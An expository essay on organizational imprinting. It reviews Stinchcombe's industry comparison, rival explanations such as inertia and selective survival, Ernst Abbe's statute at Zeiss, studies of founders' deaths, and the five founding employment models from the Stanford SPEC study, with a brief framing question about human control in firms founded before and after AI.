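# Organizational imprinting: how founding employment models persist, and what that means for firms founded before and after AI

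## What organizational imprinting is and how it can be tested

Organizational imprinting is a process in which an organization takes on features of its surroundings during a short formative period, usually its founding, and keeps them after the surroundings have changed. These can be almost any features of the organization, such as who holds authority, how it hires, which strategy it follows, or how many people must approve a payment. The term comes from the study of animals, where the zoologist Konrad Lorenz described goslings that attach themselves to the first moving thing they see soon after hatching and keep following it. Sociologists and management researchers borrowed the term to claim that when an organization was founded helps explain how it works today, beyond what its size, industry and present circumstances explain.

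If the imprinting claim holds, a new technology will affect firms differently depending on when they were founded. Older firms will keep earlier arrangements, and much of the change will have to come from new firms. If the claim is wrong, founding dates will matter little, and firms will adopt whatever is now profitable. The two cases are hard to tell apart because several ordinary processes also leave older firms with older arrangements.

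### Stinchcombe's comparison of industries

The idea goes back to 1965, when the American sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, in *Social Structure and Organizations*, set out to connect the internal life of organizations with the society around them. He used "social structure" very broadly to mean the groups, institutions, laws, population and social relations that make up an organization's environment. He noticed that organizations of a given type tend to appear in bursts, and that types from the same period share features that persist for generations. He did not use the word "imprinting", which later researchers applied to his argument.

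For his main evidence, he grouped American industries by when their typical way of organizing took shape, then compared the make-up of their workforces in the mid-twentieth century. Farming, shopkeeping and other trades older than the factory still relied heavily on owners and their unpaid relatives. Industries from the early factory age, such as textiles, had replaced family labour with wage labour but employed comparatively few clerks. Clerks and files came in with the railways and the industries that grew up alongside them. Industries that arose in the twentieth century also had clerks, and they put trained professionals in positions of authority.

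The founding period matters because founders build with what they can get. According to Talking About Organizations' *Social Structure & Organizations*, a podcast episode on the chapter, Stinchcombe pointed to the economic and technical conditions of the time, the elites who control the resources a new organization needs, and the labour market. A mill owner in 1820, for example, could not have staffed a personnel department, because nobody had yet trained to work in one.

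That explains why organizations differ at founding, but not why the differences persist. Stinchcombe offered several reasons for persistence. An old form may still be the best one available for its purpose. It may be protected by tradition and by the people who benefit from it. Or the organization may lack strong competitors, so it can survive without being better than the alternatives. These reasons lead to different predictions. A form that lasts on merit should disappear soon after a better one appears. A form defended by its beneficiaries should disappear when they lose power, which may be much later, and one that lasts for lack of competition is safe until a competitor arrives.

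The industry comparison is only suggestive. It covers industries at one point in time and does not follow individual firms, so it cannot show that any particular textile mill kept what it began with. Most of the mills working in 1950 had probably not existed in 1830. Industries also differ in the work they do, so a farm may have few clerks because it has little paperwork, not because farming is an old industry.

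### A definition in three parts

Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik proposed a more exact definition in 2013, which *Historicizing Entrepreneurial Imprinting* (Favero, Finotto and Moretti, 2016) quotes in its review of the field. The definition has three parts. An organization goes through a brief sensitive period, when it is unusually open to outside influence. During that period, it develops characteristics that reflect prominent features of its environment. Those characteristics persist even though the environment later changes significantly.

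Suppose two former bank clerks open a firm, Marlow Claims, in 1985 to process claims for small insurers. Banks at the time require two signatures on any large cheque because paper cheques are easy to forge. When the founders write the firm's procedures in its first year, they copy the practice and require two people to sign off every payment. By 2015 the cheques have gone, software catches nearly all forgeries and the banks have dropped the rule, but Marlow still has two people sign off every payment.

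Here the first year is the sensitive period, the rule reflects the banking practice of 1985, and it has outlived the conditions that made sense of it. Change any of these facts and the case weakens. Had Marlow brought in the rule in 1999 after a theft, its founding would explain nothing about it. Had the founders dreamed up the rule by themselves, it would be their invention and not a mark of the times. And if forged payments were still common in 2015, the rule would simply be good practice. (This last point sits awkwardly with Stinchcombe's suggestion that some old forms last because they are still the best. Under the stricter definition, a form that has never stopped fitting its surroundings is weak evidence of imprinting.)

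Researchers interpret the middle part of the definition broadly. Zeki Simsek and colleagues, whose review Favero and colleagues also discuss, count individuals, groups and organizations among the possible sources of an imprint, alongside the wider environment. On that reading, a founder's own convictions are part of the surroundings that shape the firm, and much of the research on founders depends on this. Founders also choose what to copy. Victoria Johnson, who studied the founding of the Paris Opera, described entrepreneurs as selecting and combining elements of the environment while powerful outsiders help or hinder them. Marlow's founders, for example, chose to copy the signatures from banks in 1985, when they could have copied many other things.

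Favero and colleagues argue that studies in strategy and entrepreneurship have mostly assumed imprinting instead of explaining it. These studies correlate a condition at founding with an outcome years later, but they don't examine what people did in between. Favero and colleagues would rather study the arguments inside the firm, where founders defend their view of the business and other people push alternatives. In Marlow's case, that means finding out who wanted to drop the second signature in 1995, who objected, and why the objectors won.

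Some older work comes close to identifying a mechanism. According to Favero and colleagues, a 1989 study by Warren Boeker found that the persistence of a firm's first dominant strategy depended on how much influence the strategy had given particular departments and how much ownership the founding managers had kept. This fits the idea of vested interests fairly well, since persistence varied with the power of the people attached to the strategy.

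The idea is also hard to refute, and newer reviews have if anything made this worse. Favero and colleagues list several things that may happen to an imprint: it may persist, perhaps with a new function, grow stronger, decay, or combine with a later imprint to form something new. Firms may also go through more sensitive periods after their founding. All this is realistic, but it means that a researcher who finds the old feature intact can call it an imprint, one who finds it gone can call that decay, and one who finds a new feature can call it a second imprint. The claim can be tested only if the researcher names the sensitive period, the feature and the relevant change in the firm's surroundings before looking at what the firm did.

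### Rival explanations and the data that would separate them

**Structural inertia** is the tendency of organizations to change their basic features more slowly than their environment changes. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman gave the idea its best-known form in 1984. Outsiders prefer to deal with organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. To do both, an organization has to reproduce the same structure every day, which makes that structure hard to change. *Unpacking the Liability of Aging* (Ruef, 2002) applies this argument to mature organizations. Changes to core features such as goals may be especially risky for them, while changes to products or technologies may disrupt them less.

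Inertia covers only the last part of the definition of imprinting. It concerns how slowly a feature changes, regardless of its origin, so a rule that Marlow adopted in its fourteenth year could be as inert as one from its first. To distinguish imprinting from inertia, a researcher needs to know when each firm adopted each feature. If features from the founding period outlast equally central features adopted later, and also match the conditions of the founding year, imprinting explains something that inertia doesn't. If features are equally slow to change whenever they were adopted, inertia is enough to explain their persistence.

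**Path dependence** is a process in which an early step makes further steps in the same direction more beneficial, so even an accidental choice can determine where a firm ends up. Suppose Marlow buys a filing system in 1985 because its salesman happened to call first. Every clerk who learns the system, and every insurer that formats its claims to suit it, makes switching later more expensive. Neither the purchase nor the growing expense of switching reflects conditions particular to 1985.

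Comparing firms founded in the same place and year is useful because they should resemble each other if founding conditions shaped them, and diverge if accidents did. Records of switching costs also help. This kind of path dependence requires benefits that grow with use, while an imprint can last even if the feature's benefits don't grow or it harms the firm. The two often occur together, since an imprint may well be the first step on a path, so a study that finds one has not ruled out the other.

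**Selective survival** is a more serious problem, because it can make practices look persistent even when firms change them all the time. Suppose 200 firms open in the same year, 100 with a two-signature rule and 100 without. Over the next ten years, half the firms in each group switch to the other arrangement. A firm's original rule then does not help predict its present one, because half of each group now has the rule. But suppose switching is disruptive, and 80 per cent of the firms that switched then close, compared with 20 per cent of those that did not switch.

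| What the firms did | Firms | Closed | Still open |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Began with the rule and kept it | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Began with the rule and dropped it | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Began without the rule and stayed without | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Began without the rule and adopted it | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| All firms | 200 | 100 | 100 |

A researcher who arrives afterwards can survey only the 100 firms that are still open. Among these, 80 per cent of the firms that began with the rule have it, compared with 20 per cent of those that began without it. Although half of all the firms changed, the survey makes persistence look strong.

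Differences in survival can also look like the imprint of an era. Suppose 100 firms open in 1985 and 50 of them, chosen at random, adopt the rule. Forgery then ruins 45 of the firms without the rule and 10 of the firms with it. Of the 45 survivors, 40 (89 per cent) have the rule. A later visitor might suppose that founders in 1985 had absorbed the caution of their time, when the rule is common only because more of the firms without it failed.

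A good test of imprinting follows firms from founding, includes those that later closed, and measures the feature thought to be imprinted more than once in each firm. The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies (SPEC), which began studying young Silicon Valley technology firms in 1994, is valuable in large part because it recorded both changes in employment practices and firm failures. Even careful studies tend to miss ventures that failed before researchers could list them, and new ventures fail at a high rate.

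**Age and calendar time** cause trouble of a different sort, because simple arithmetic links them to the founding year:

age = calendar year − founding year

Data from a single year can't separate the effect of a firm's founding date from the effect of its age, because the firms founded earliest are also the oldest. If firms founded in 1985 have thicker rulebooks in 2025 than firms founded in 2015, perhaps founders favored rules more in 1985, or perhaps all firms add rules as they age. Comparing the 1985 firms in 1995 with the 2015 firms in 2025, when both groups are ten years old, removes the difference in age, but a law passed between those years could also explain the gap.

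More data of the same kind will not solve this, because any two of founding year, age and calendar year determine the third. No statistical method can separate their linear effects without a further assumption. Researchers can, however, measure the conditions that the founding year stands for. Suppose forgery was common in one town in 1985 and rare in another. Firms founded that year in the two towns are always the same age, but they started under different conditions. If the firms from the town where forgery was common still require more signatures in 2025, when the towns no longer differ, neither age nor calendar time can explain the difference.

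Ruef examines the same problem for the failure of firms, using data on 766 businesses founded between 1945 and 1999. He studies the hazard, which is the rate at which firms that are still open close. Earlier researchers had proposed several ways the hazard might vary with a firm's age. It might be highest at the start, when roles, routines and trust do not yet exist, which Stinchcombe called the "liability of newness". Or it might rise after a honeymoon of a few years, once the founders have used up their initial money and goodwill. Ruef argues that such patterns may partly reflect unmeasured differences between firms, including the resources founders bring, how rigid the firm is as society changes, and what founders do to win support. Accounting for those differences may shrink or eliminate an apparent effect of age.

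In two further patterns, the hazard rises late in a firm's life. Under the liability of obsolescence, a firm locks into the strategy and structure of its early years, and its environment then changes. Under the liability of senescence, ageing itself raises the hazard as rules, sunk costs and entrenched leaders accumulate. Only obsolescence involves imprinting. Ruef explains that the two could be distinguished in an unchanging environment. The hazard would still rise under senescence, but it would not rise under obsolescence because the firm would continue to fit its surroundings. Real environments seldom stay the same, so the practical test is to measure the pace of change and compare slow-changing industries with fast-changing ones.

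Ruef also raises the possibility that old firms fail because their managers attempt disruptive changes when the firm has become hard to change. If so, a high failure rate among old firms would reflect the harm done by abandoning an early model rather than by keeping it.

Comparing firms founded before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 confounds founding period with age, because every firm in the first group is older than every firm in the second.

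The question about AI is whether firms founded before it was widely available will keep human control of their decisions because they began with it, and whether firms built around AI will lack that control because they began without it. Human control means that named people can review, stop and answer for what a firm's systems do. It is different from human labour, because a company of five may have someone who can stop every automated decision while a company with thousands of employees may have nobody who can stop even one.

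## Ernst Abbe's rules at the Zeiss optical works

Favero and colleagues called for studies that look inside the firm. Such studies need unusually good records, which the German optical company Zeiss has. In *Mechanisms of organizational imprinting*, Markus Becker (2025) traced the firm from 1846 to 1990 using more than 300 documents from the archives of Zeiss and its sister glassworks.

Carl Zeiss opened his workshop in Jena in 1846 and was soon making microscopes. In 1865 he asked Ernst Abbe, a physicist at the local university, to find a scientific basis for designing them. Abbe joined the firm the following year, became a co-owner in 1876 and took charge when Zeiss died in 1888. In 1891 he transferred the business to a foundation he had set up and named after Zeiss.

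According to Becker, Zeiss and Abbe had two "blueprints", or ideas about how to do the firm's main tasks. The first was to manufacture with extreme precision. Zeiss inspected the work himself, and around 1885 he took a hammer to a set of microscope stands that did not satisfy him and told their maker that the two of them were done with each other. The second was to design lenses by calculation. Lens makers of the time worked by trial and error, which Zeiss disliked so much that in 1850 he asked a local mathematician for a theory. That attempt failed, but Abbe had a working theory by 1872, and from then on he calculated every part of a microscope before the workshop made it.

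Neither idea was about how to hire or who should report to whom, which an employment blueprint covers. Becker's most interesting claim is that both ideas shaped the organization anyway.

### How the two ideas became an organization

Until the early 1870s, each Zeiss craftsman built a whole instrument. As the firm grew from fewer than 40 employees to more than 350 by 1889, Zeiss and Abbe separated product development from manufacturing, and Abbe then split development into calculation and technical drawing. He did all the calculations himself until he brought in another expert in 1879, and he added more in the 1880s. He also gave the specialists their own offices, with the first drawing office in 1893 and two calculation offices by 1899. Later managers kept adding specialist offices, and by 1943 the firm had five for calculation.

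Calculation offices need physicists, so the firm hired them, and by 1903 it employed 24 scientists. The scientists needed suitable problems, so Abbe chose new products that could build on their existing results. His successor, Siegfried Czapski, explained that a product's expected profit mattered less than whether it would use and extend the firm's scientific skills. This is close to path dependence, since each step made the next one in the same direction more worthwhile. It is also a candidate for imprinting, because the first step came from an identifiable idea rather than an accident.

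Abbe also taught people directly. For two years he questioned one employee, Max Fischer, for two hours a day about every part of the business, down to individual letters. He stopped only when he was convinced that Fischer would act as Abbe would. August Löber, the first person Zeiss hired, did much of the teaching on the shop floor. Abbe credited him with training all the firm's optical workers, either in person or through others.

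Managers also learned by watching Abbe, who did research, reorganized manufacturing and ran the business. Even shortly before he retired, he would not delegate the smallest matters to an intermediate layer of managers. His successors took this breadth as the model for their own jobs. Between 1919 and 1940, members of the management board were involved in 27 per cent of patents.

### What Abbe wrote down

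The last mechanism in Becker's account is formal rules. Abbe's statute for the foundation took effect in 1896 and ran to 122 paragraphs. Every employee received a copy, according to *Statute*, the Carl Zeiss Foundation's short history of the document. Abbe wrote in a commentary that he wanted to set down for the future what the firm already did without formal rules. Buenstorf and Murmann (2005), in *Ernst Abbe's scientific management*, treat his principles as a worked-out theory of how to run a science-based firm.

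Much of the Carl Zeiss-Stiftung statute sets out who may decide what. Under the revised text, a board of at most four equal members ran each business. At least one had to be a scientific expert, and all had to keep doing ordinary scientific, technical or commercial work as well. Their pay could not depend on the firm's profits. The foundation could not sell the firms, and it could enter only businesses that kept science and technology closely linked. A commissioner, who had to be a senior public official, could inspect the books at any time and settled disagreements among board members. Large investments needed his consent even when the board was unanimous. This was literal human control, since a particular person could review a decision and stop it.

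The employment terms were generous for their time. An employee who joined before age 40 had a legal claim to a disability pension after five years. One dismissed without fault after three years' service received half a year's pay. The revised text also gave severance pay to employees who lost their jobs to improvements in production after as little as six months' service. In practice, the firm sometimes went further than its rules. ZEISS's *Ernst Abbe* dates the eight-hour day to 1900, although the 1906 revision still allowed nine hours.

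The firm also capped managers' pay at ten times the average income of workers over 25 who had been with it for more than three years, according to a 1930 lecture by its head of personnel. A 1945 Allied report on the firm, transcribed in part on the web page *carl zeiss stiftung*, reproduces the lecture. Readers can compare the old terms with those in the statutes that the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung (2024) now publishes, though collective agreements can vary several of the modern ones.

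| Subject | Abbe's statute, as revised | Statutes of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Working day | At most nine hours | In principle, at most eight hours |
| Paid leave after a year's service | Six days | At least 15 days |
| Extra pay for overtime | At least 25 per cent | At least 25 per cent |
| Cuts to established pay | Forbidden, even if hours fall | The firm may not impose them alone |
| Pay of top managers | At most ten times the workers' average | In reasonable proportion to duties, performance and the company's position |
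| Scientist on the management board | At least one | No such requirement |
| Sale of the firm | Forbidden | Forbidden, unless the firm's survival is at risk |

Much of this persistence is weak evidence for imprinting. The foundation points out that German labour law adopted similar principles about half a century after Abbe, so a limit on working hours no longer sets Zeiss apart. The ten-times pay ceiling would still set it apart, but it no longer exists. The best evidence in the table is the ban on selling the firm, an unusual rule that has lasted through more than a century of changes in how companies raise money.

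### What survived war and division

In 1933 the Nazi administration ordered the firm to replace the foundation's representative with a loyal employee and to rewrite the statute. The directors filed a formal complaint, even though the leading local Nazi had threatened them with a concentration camp. They had to accept some changes, but these lasted only as long as the regime.

The war did far more damage. The firm lost its patent documents, technical drawings and many of its employees. In 1945 the US Army took 77 of the firm's most important employees west before Soviet forces occupied Jena. Those employees started a second Zeiss firm, which settled in Oberkochen. In 1948 the eastern authorities nationalized the Jena works and suspended the statute there. The two firms merged after German reunification in 1990.

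Becker sorts what lasted into structural, behavioural and product imprints. Structural imprints include job roles, offices and the make-up of the workforce. Managers in both halves of Germany again set up offices for calculation, product development and measurement. In the West, department heads were again responsible for everything from research to sales, an arrangement that lasted in principle until the mid-1960s.

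Behavioural imprints are ways of working. Both firms continued to design by calculation, and the western managers refused to relax their standards of precision even in the hardest years after the war. The product imprint is the range of products the firm made. Becker cites Bruce Kogut and Udo Zander, who found that four decades after the split the two firms' patents still fell into much the same technical classes, with a correlation of 0.93, even though one firm operated in a market economy and the other under central planning.

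Some rules and practices did not last. The statute forbade moving the works away from Jena, but the western firm was based elsewhere because of the politics of 1945. The Jena firm set up central research and development departments in 1946, although Abbe's successors had mostly left such work to the product departments. In its last years, the Jena firm had no scientist on its top board, which is consistent with the idea that the rule requiring one needed legal force to survive indefinitely.

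It is unclear how much of this is imprinting. The 77 people who went west took their habits with them, so the break between the old firm and the new one was less complete than the loss of buildings and papers suggests. Precision and calculation may also have lasted because they are still the best way to make lenses, which would explain their persistence without imprinting. Two lens makers with the same skills would probably patent similar things anyway, and a comparison with unrelated optical firms would show how much of the 0.93 patent figure is specific to Zeiss.

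Zeiss's decentralized research is better evidence of imprinting because it lasted while common practice changed. Between the world wars, many companies set up central research departments, and Zeiss was slow to follow.

Two features of the study limit how far its findings apply to other firms. First, Abbe arrived twenty years after the founding, so Becker has to treat the move from craft work to science-based production as a second sensitive period, and Becker identified that period already knowing its results. Second, Becker chose Zeiss because it was an extreme case of persistence. Studying an extreme case is a sensible way to find mechanisms, but it doesn't show how often they work.

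### When the founders leave early

Abbe spent more than thirty years at Zeiss, and few founders stay that long. In *Imprinting beyond the founding phase*, De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips (2020) observed a social venture, a business with a social purpose, whose founders left soon after starting it. The remaining members carried the first imprint forward from below. New leaders and outside pressures then altered it through "imprint reforming" and "imprint coupling", which produced a "sedimented" imprint, with later layers on top of the first. The original imprint persisted, but its function and form changed.

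Suppose Marlow Claims, the imaginary insurance office, still requires two signatures in 2025, but the second now comes from a trainee who signs to learn the work. A researcher counting signatures would find the founding rule intact, even though it no longer works as a check on payments. A company could likewise keep a human approval step long after the person approving had lost any real power to refuse.

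Becker notes that in the social venture, people justified changes by relating them to the original imprint. Zeiss has made a similar practice legally binding. Under the 2024 statutes, the foundation may amend a provision only if new conditions have made it impossible, impracticable or contrary to the founder's discernible intentions. Any employee can challenge an amendment in court within twelve months. If nobody does, or if the challenge fails, the amendment counts as the will of Abbe, who died in 1905.

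### What founders' deaths can show

Neither case shows how much founders matter in ordinary firms. Comparing firms that keep their founders with firms that lose them doesn't show this either, because founders often leave, or investors replace them (as in some of the SPEC firms), when the business is already changing. A founder's death is much less likely to depend on how the firm is doing, so economists use founders' deaths as natural experiments.

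The strongest of these studies, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (Becker and Hvide, 2022), examined the deaths of nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs, defined as people who owned at least 10 per cent of a firm at its founding. The data cover 73,000 Norwegian firms founded between 1999 and 2015, according to Monash University's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?* The study matched firms that lost an entrepreneur with firms that had looked similar at the start but had not lost one, and compared how the two groups changed.

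Suppose one firm's sales fall from 10 million kroner to 5 million after its founder dies, while sales at its matched firm grow from 10 million to 11 million. The estimated effect is a loss of 6 million, the sum of the 5 million the first firm lost and the 1 million of growth it missed. This method is called difference-in-differences.

After a founder's death, sales at larger start-ups fell by about 60 per cent on average. The main harm to small start-ups was closure. In a working-paper version, survival was about 20 percentage points lower two years after a death, and employment about 17 per cent lower. Firms more than eight years old also suffered a major setback. Becker and Hvide attribute the losses to what was special about the founder rather than to the disruption of changing leaders.

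American data show a similar pattern. NBER's *Assessing the Importance of Key Personnel at Startup Firms* summarizes a study of start-ups launched between 1990 and 2015, including 25,000 that lost a founder or early employee to a premature death. Those 25,000 firms did persistently worse on survival, growth and productivity. Losing a founder did the most harm, but losing another early employee also hurt performance.

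These studies measure sales, jobs and survival, so they show that founders matter a great deal, but not that founders leave an imprint. A firm can lose most of its sales and keep all its rules. The large losses after a founder's death may even be evidence against imprinting, at least for the founder's skills and contacts. If the firm had absorbed them, as Zeiss absorbed Abbe's methods of calculation, it should have lost less when the founder died.

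Difference-in-differences also misses imprints, because it subtracts whatever stays the same and imprints persist. If two firms both require two signatures before and after one firm's founder dies, the rule adds nothing to the estimate, even if it came from the founders.

The same deaths could still provide a good test if researchers recorded the firms' practices as well as their sales. They would need to know how each firm hired and who could approve what, before the death and several years after it, and which of these arrangements the founder had introduced. If the founder's arrangements lasted as long in the firms that lost their founders as in the matched firms, they no longer depended on the founder's presence. Faster fading would mean that they still depended on it when the founder died. As in any test of imprinting, researchers would also have to include the firms that closed.

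## Five founding employment models in Silicon Valley start-ups

The studies of founders' deaths recorded sales and jobs, but not how firms hired people or checked their work. In SPEC, the Stanford study of young technology firms, researchers asked founders about both. Its best-known findings are that firms that changed their founder's employment model lost more employees and failed more often, and that the publicly traded ones gained less value. These results depend on knowing each founder's original intentions, which the researchers had to infer from interviews held several years later.

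### The firms and the interviews

*Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) describes how the project found its firms. In 1994 the researchers listed 676 Silicon Valley technology firms that were no more than ten years old and had at least ten employees. They wrote to 250 of them, and 109 agreed to take part. Over the next year they added 42 firms from a newer directory and 22 very young firms found in the business press. The typical firm was six years old at the first visit, and about a tenth turned out to be more than ten years old.

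The firms made computers, software, chips, telecommunications equipment, or medical and biological products. Because they shared a region and a broad sector, they faced much the same labour market and laws, so these are unlikely to explain why their founders thought differently about employment. SPEC limited the firms' age because people forget, and their size because very small firms hardly need formal arrangements. These limits exclude any start-up that closed before it reached ten employees. If one employment model tends to make firms close in their first year, it would look rare in SPEC.

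The chief executive of each firm named the founder who knew most about its origins. An interviewer spent about an hour with that founder and asked whether there had been "an organizational model or blueprint in mind" at the start. Chief executives answered the same question about the present. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) reports that about two-thirds of the founders could describe some plan for managing people, and almost half had a very clear one. Some had copied universities or Japanese companies. Others rejected the idea. "Models are a source of failure for start-ups," said one, who thought a firm should succeed first and write down its principles later.

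### Attachment, selection and control

The interviewers asked founders about their first hires and early employment practices without a set list of dimensions to cover. The researchers noticed only later, when they analysed the transcripts, that founders' answers differed mainly in three ways. MIT Sloan's course *Designing and Leading the Entrepreneurial Organization*, which uses the SPEC results, phrases these as questions: Why do people work here? What does the firm look for when it hires? How does the boss know that people are doing the right thing when nobody is watching?

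**Attachment** is what keeps people at the firm. Founders relied on love (a family-like bond with the company and its people), interesting work, or money.

**Selection** is what the firm hires for. Some founders wanted skills a new employee could use at once. Others wanted long-term potential, often for projects nobody had thought of yet, and a third group wanted people who would fit in with their colleagues.

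**Control** is how the firm coordinates work and keeps it up to standard. Founders could rely on peers and the firm's culture, on the professional norms that scientists and engineers learn in training, on formal rules, or on their own direct oversight. All four are ways of controlling employees, which is different from human control of a firm's systems. A founder could watch every employee closely and still have no way to stop a program that approves payments.

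Three options for attachment, three for selection and four for control give 36 possible combinations. Burton (2001), in *The Company They Keep*, counted how many founders had chosen each. Of the 154 founders she could classify, 88 (57 per cent) had chosen one of five combinations.

| Type | People stay for | Firm hires for | Control by | Founders | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
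| Star | Work | Potential | Professional norms | 13 | 2 |
| Engineering | Work | Skills | Peers | 50 | 40 |
| Commitment | Love | Fit | Peers | 11 | 4 |
| Bureaucracy | Work | Skills | Formal rules | 8 | 7 |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct oversight | 6 | 2 |

The last column shows how many founders would fall into each type if their answers were unrelated, since popular answers often coincide by chance. About 66 per cent of founders relied on work, 63 per cent hired for skills and 63 per cent left control to peers. Chance alone would therefore put 0.66 × 0.63 × 0.63, or about 26 per cent, in the engineering type, which is 40 of the 154 founders. The other expected numbers come from the same calculation.

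Founders chose the star, commitment and autocracy models several times more often than chance would predict, so these count as real packages by this standard. Engineering was only somewhat more common than chance would predict, and bureaucracy was barely more common. Even the strong results are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers identified the types after looking at these same firms.

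### What the five types look like

A **star** firm works like a university department. Suppose two biochemists leave their university to develop a heart drug. They hire a brilliant graduate who has never worked on hearts, give her a laboratory and let her choose her own experiments. They assume her training has taught her what good work is.

An **engineering** firm is closer to a project team. Suppose a start-up has to get a network switch working by March. It hires a chip designer who has built one before and puts him on a team with four other engineers, who check his work and expect him to check theirs. When the switch is finished, the team breaks up, and he may well leave for a company with a more interesting chip to design.

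A **commitment** firm takes the family as its model. Its founder might turn down the best programmer who applies because the other employees doubt he would stay, and hire a slower one everybody likes. Such founders admired Hewlett-Packard, and one remembered that Bill Hewlett still cooked hamburgers at the company picnic.

**Bureaucracy** differs from the engineering model only in how the firm controls work. Suppose a company makes heart monitors for hospitals. Its engineers also have interesting problems and the right skills, but to change a line of code they must fill in a form, run a fixed set of tests and get a signature.

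In an **autocracy**, the founder pays people to do what they are told. The owner of a small circuit-board workshop might hire people who can already solder, pay them by the hour and walk the floor inspecting boards. One SPEC founder of an assembly business summed up the model as "you work, you get paid".

MIT Sloan teaches each type through a well-known company: Apple for star, Data General for engineering, Hewlett-Packard for commitment, Sun Microsystems for bureaucracy and Cypress Semiconductor for autocracy. These companies were not in the SPEC sample. Cypress loosened its controls under the same chief executive, T.J. Rodgers. By 1997 he had made the company's system for setting and tracking goals voluntary, and MIT Sloan reports that only about half the managers still used it.

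Founders seem to have taken these models partly from their industries. Burton found the star model in 9 of 22 medical firms but only 2 of 72 computer firms. Medical start-ups recruit heavily from university laboratories, so this fits the idea that new firms copy their surroundings. It also fits the simpler idea that scientists work best when left alone. However, within industries, Burton found no significant link between a firm's employment model and its business strategy, such as inventing new technology or keeping costs low. This makes it less likely that founders simply chose the model that suited their business plan.

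### Unclear answers and unusual combinations

Many founders gave mixed answers. Nearly all thought pay mattered, for example, even if they thought exciting work mattered more. Two senior researchers read each transcript separately and chose the option the founder had stressed most on each dimension. When no option clearly stood out, they recorded work for attachment, skills for selection and peers for control. Those three answers make up the engineering type, so engineering was the default.

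Suppose a founder said that employees stayed equally for the pay and the work, had no strong views on hiring, and expected the team to solve problems with some help from a rulebook. The rule would classify this founder as favoring the engineering model. This makes some sense, since engineering is the usual culture of Silicon Valley start-ups and probably what a founder without a plan would end up with. The two researchers agreed on most firms, and when they disagreed, they usually decided that the transcript was unclear and again used the default. The engineering group therefore includes both founders who wanted that model and founders who had no definite model.

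The rule may have made a large difference to the counts. Baron and colleagues reported in 1996 that 16 founders among the project's first firms fitted the star type, 17 engineering and 16 commitment. Burton's larger sample had 13, 50 and 11. Adding firms can't reduce a count, so the researchers must have reclassified some founders or dropped some firms. The 1996 version also had only four types. It combined formal rules and close supervision in a single "factory" type, which later work replaced with bureaucracy and autocracy.

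Many founders fitted none of the five types. They were the largest group in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006), at 70 of 156 founders. One founder's family business, described in the earlier interviews, shows how types could be mixed. It hired through its neighbourhood and church and wanted employees to feel like relatives, but a salesman who lived in his sales area had to drive some thirty miles to the office every morning to check in.

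Burton notes that of the 66 start-ups in her count that matched none of the five types, 64 differed from one of the types by only one answer. This is less impressive than it sounds, because 23 of the 31 other possible combinations of answers are that close to a type.

Classifying the misfits required judgment, and the researchers changed their approach over time. Earlier analyses grouped some of the near misses with the closest type. The 2006 analysis separated them because doing so made the differences between types larger and more statistically significant. Separating them is reasonable if they really are muddled versions of the pure types. But choosing categories partly because they give stronger results tends to make those results look better than they would in a new sample.

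### How many firms kept the founder's model

Hannan and colleagues compared each founder's type with that of the chief executive at the time of the visit. The two matched in 94 of 156 firms, or 60 per cent.

| Founder's type | Firms | Chief executive had the same type | Chief executive had moved to bureaucracy | Other change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Star | 13 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Engineering | 49 | 25 | 12 | 12 |
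| Commitment | 11 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Bureaucracy | 8 | 5 | – | 3 |
| Autocracy | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| None of the five | 70 | 48 | 8 | 14 |
| All firms | 156 | 94 | 21 | 41 |

The 60 per cent figure overstates how durable the models were. In 48 of the 94 matching firms, neither the founder's model nor the chief executive's fitted any of the five types, and some of these firms had switched from one unusual combination to another. About half of all the firms had changed on at least one of the three dimensions.

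About 46 firms would have matched even if the chief executive's type were unrelated to the founder's, because engineering and "none of the five" are so common. About twice that many did match, so there is some persistence to explain.

Much of this persistence may be due to founders staying in charge. MIT Sloan's figures show that a founder still ran 55 per cent of the firms in 1996, so in many cases the same person could have described both the original model and the current one. Baron and colleagues reported in 2001 that 64 per cent of firms with a founder still as chief executive had changed on none of the three dimensions, compared with 24 per cent of firms where somebody else had taken over. For comparison, two founders picked at random from Burton's sample would agree on all three dimensions about 13 per cent of the time.

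So only a little of the founder's thinking seems to have survived a change of leader, though some of these firms may already have been changing when the founder was replaced. These founders also had far less time than Ernst Abbe to train people to think as they did.

The clearest movement was towards bureaucracy, the model of 8 founders and, later, 26 chief executives. Twelve of the 49 engineering firms became bureaucracies, but none of the 11 commitment firms did. Part of the reason is how the researchers defined the types. An engineering firm becomes a bureaucracy by changing one answer, from peers to formal rules, while a commitment firm would have to change all three. The engineering firm's change is also an easy one for a growing company whose employees no longer all know one another. With only 11 commitment firms, the fact that none became bureaucracies is weak evidence that commitment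 protects a company from bureaucracy.

### Could founders remember what they had planned?

All of this relies on founders' memories. A founder whose company is now full of procedures might honestly believe that this was always the plan. The researchers address this problem mainly with a measure called managerial intensity, which is roughly the share of a firm's workforce that does management and administration.

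*Building the iron cage* (Baron, 1999) found that firms became more heavily managed when their founders had favoured bureaucracy, especially compared with firms whose founders had favoured commitment. But the current chief executive's model did not predict how heavily managed the firm was.

The researchers found that founders' answers matched the number of managers better than chief executives' answers did, which counts against faulty memory as an explanation. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, 20 of them managers, and everyone there adjusts their story to match what they see around them. The chief executive, describing the firm today, should talk a great deal about rules and procedures. The founder, describing a plan from six years ago, has less reason to, so the chief executive's answers should match the number of managers better.

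This argument assumes that founders and chief executives distort their accounts in the same way. Chief executives may have described the company they wanted instead of the one they had. One struggling with 20 managers might well have praised teamwork. If founders adjusted their memories to fit the present, the result would look the same. However, some founders admitted that their original models had been naive, which people don't usually say when they revise the past to flatter themselves. Baron and colleagues called their findings suggestive, not definitive. Interviewing founders in a company's first months would have been a better check.

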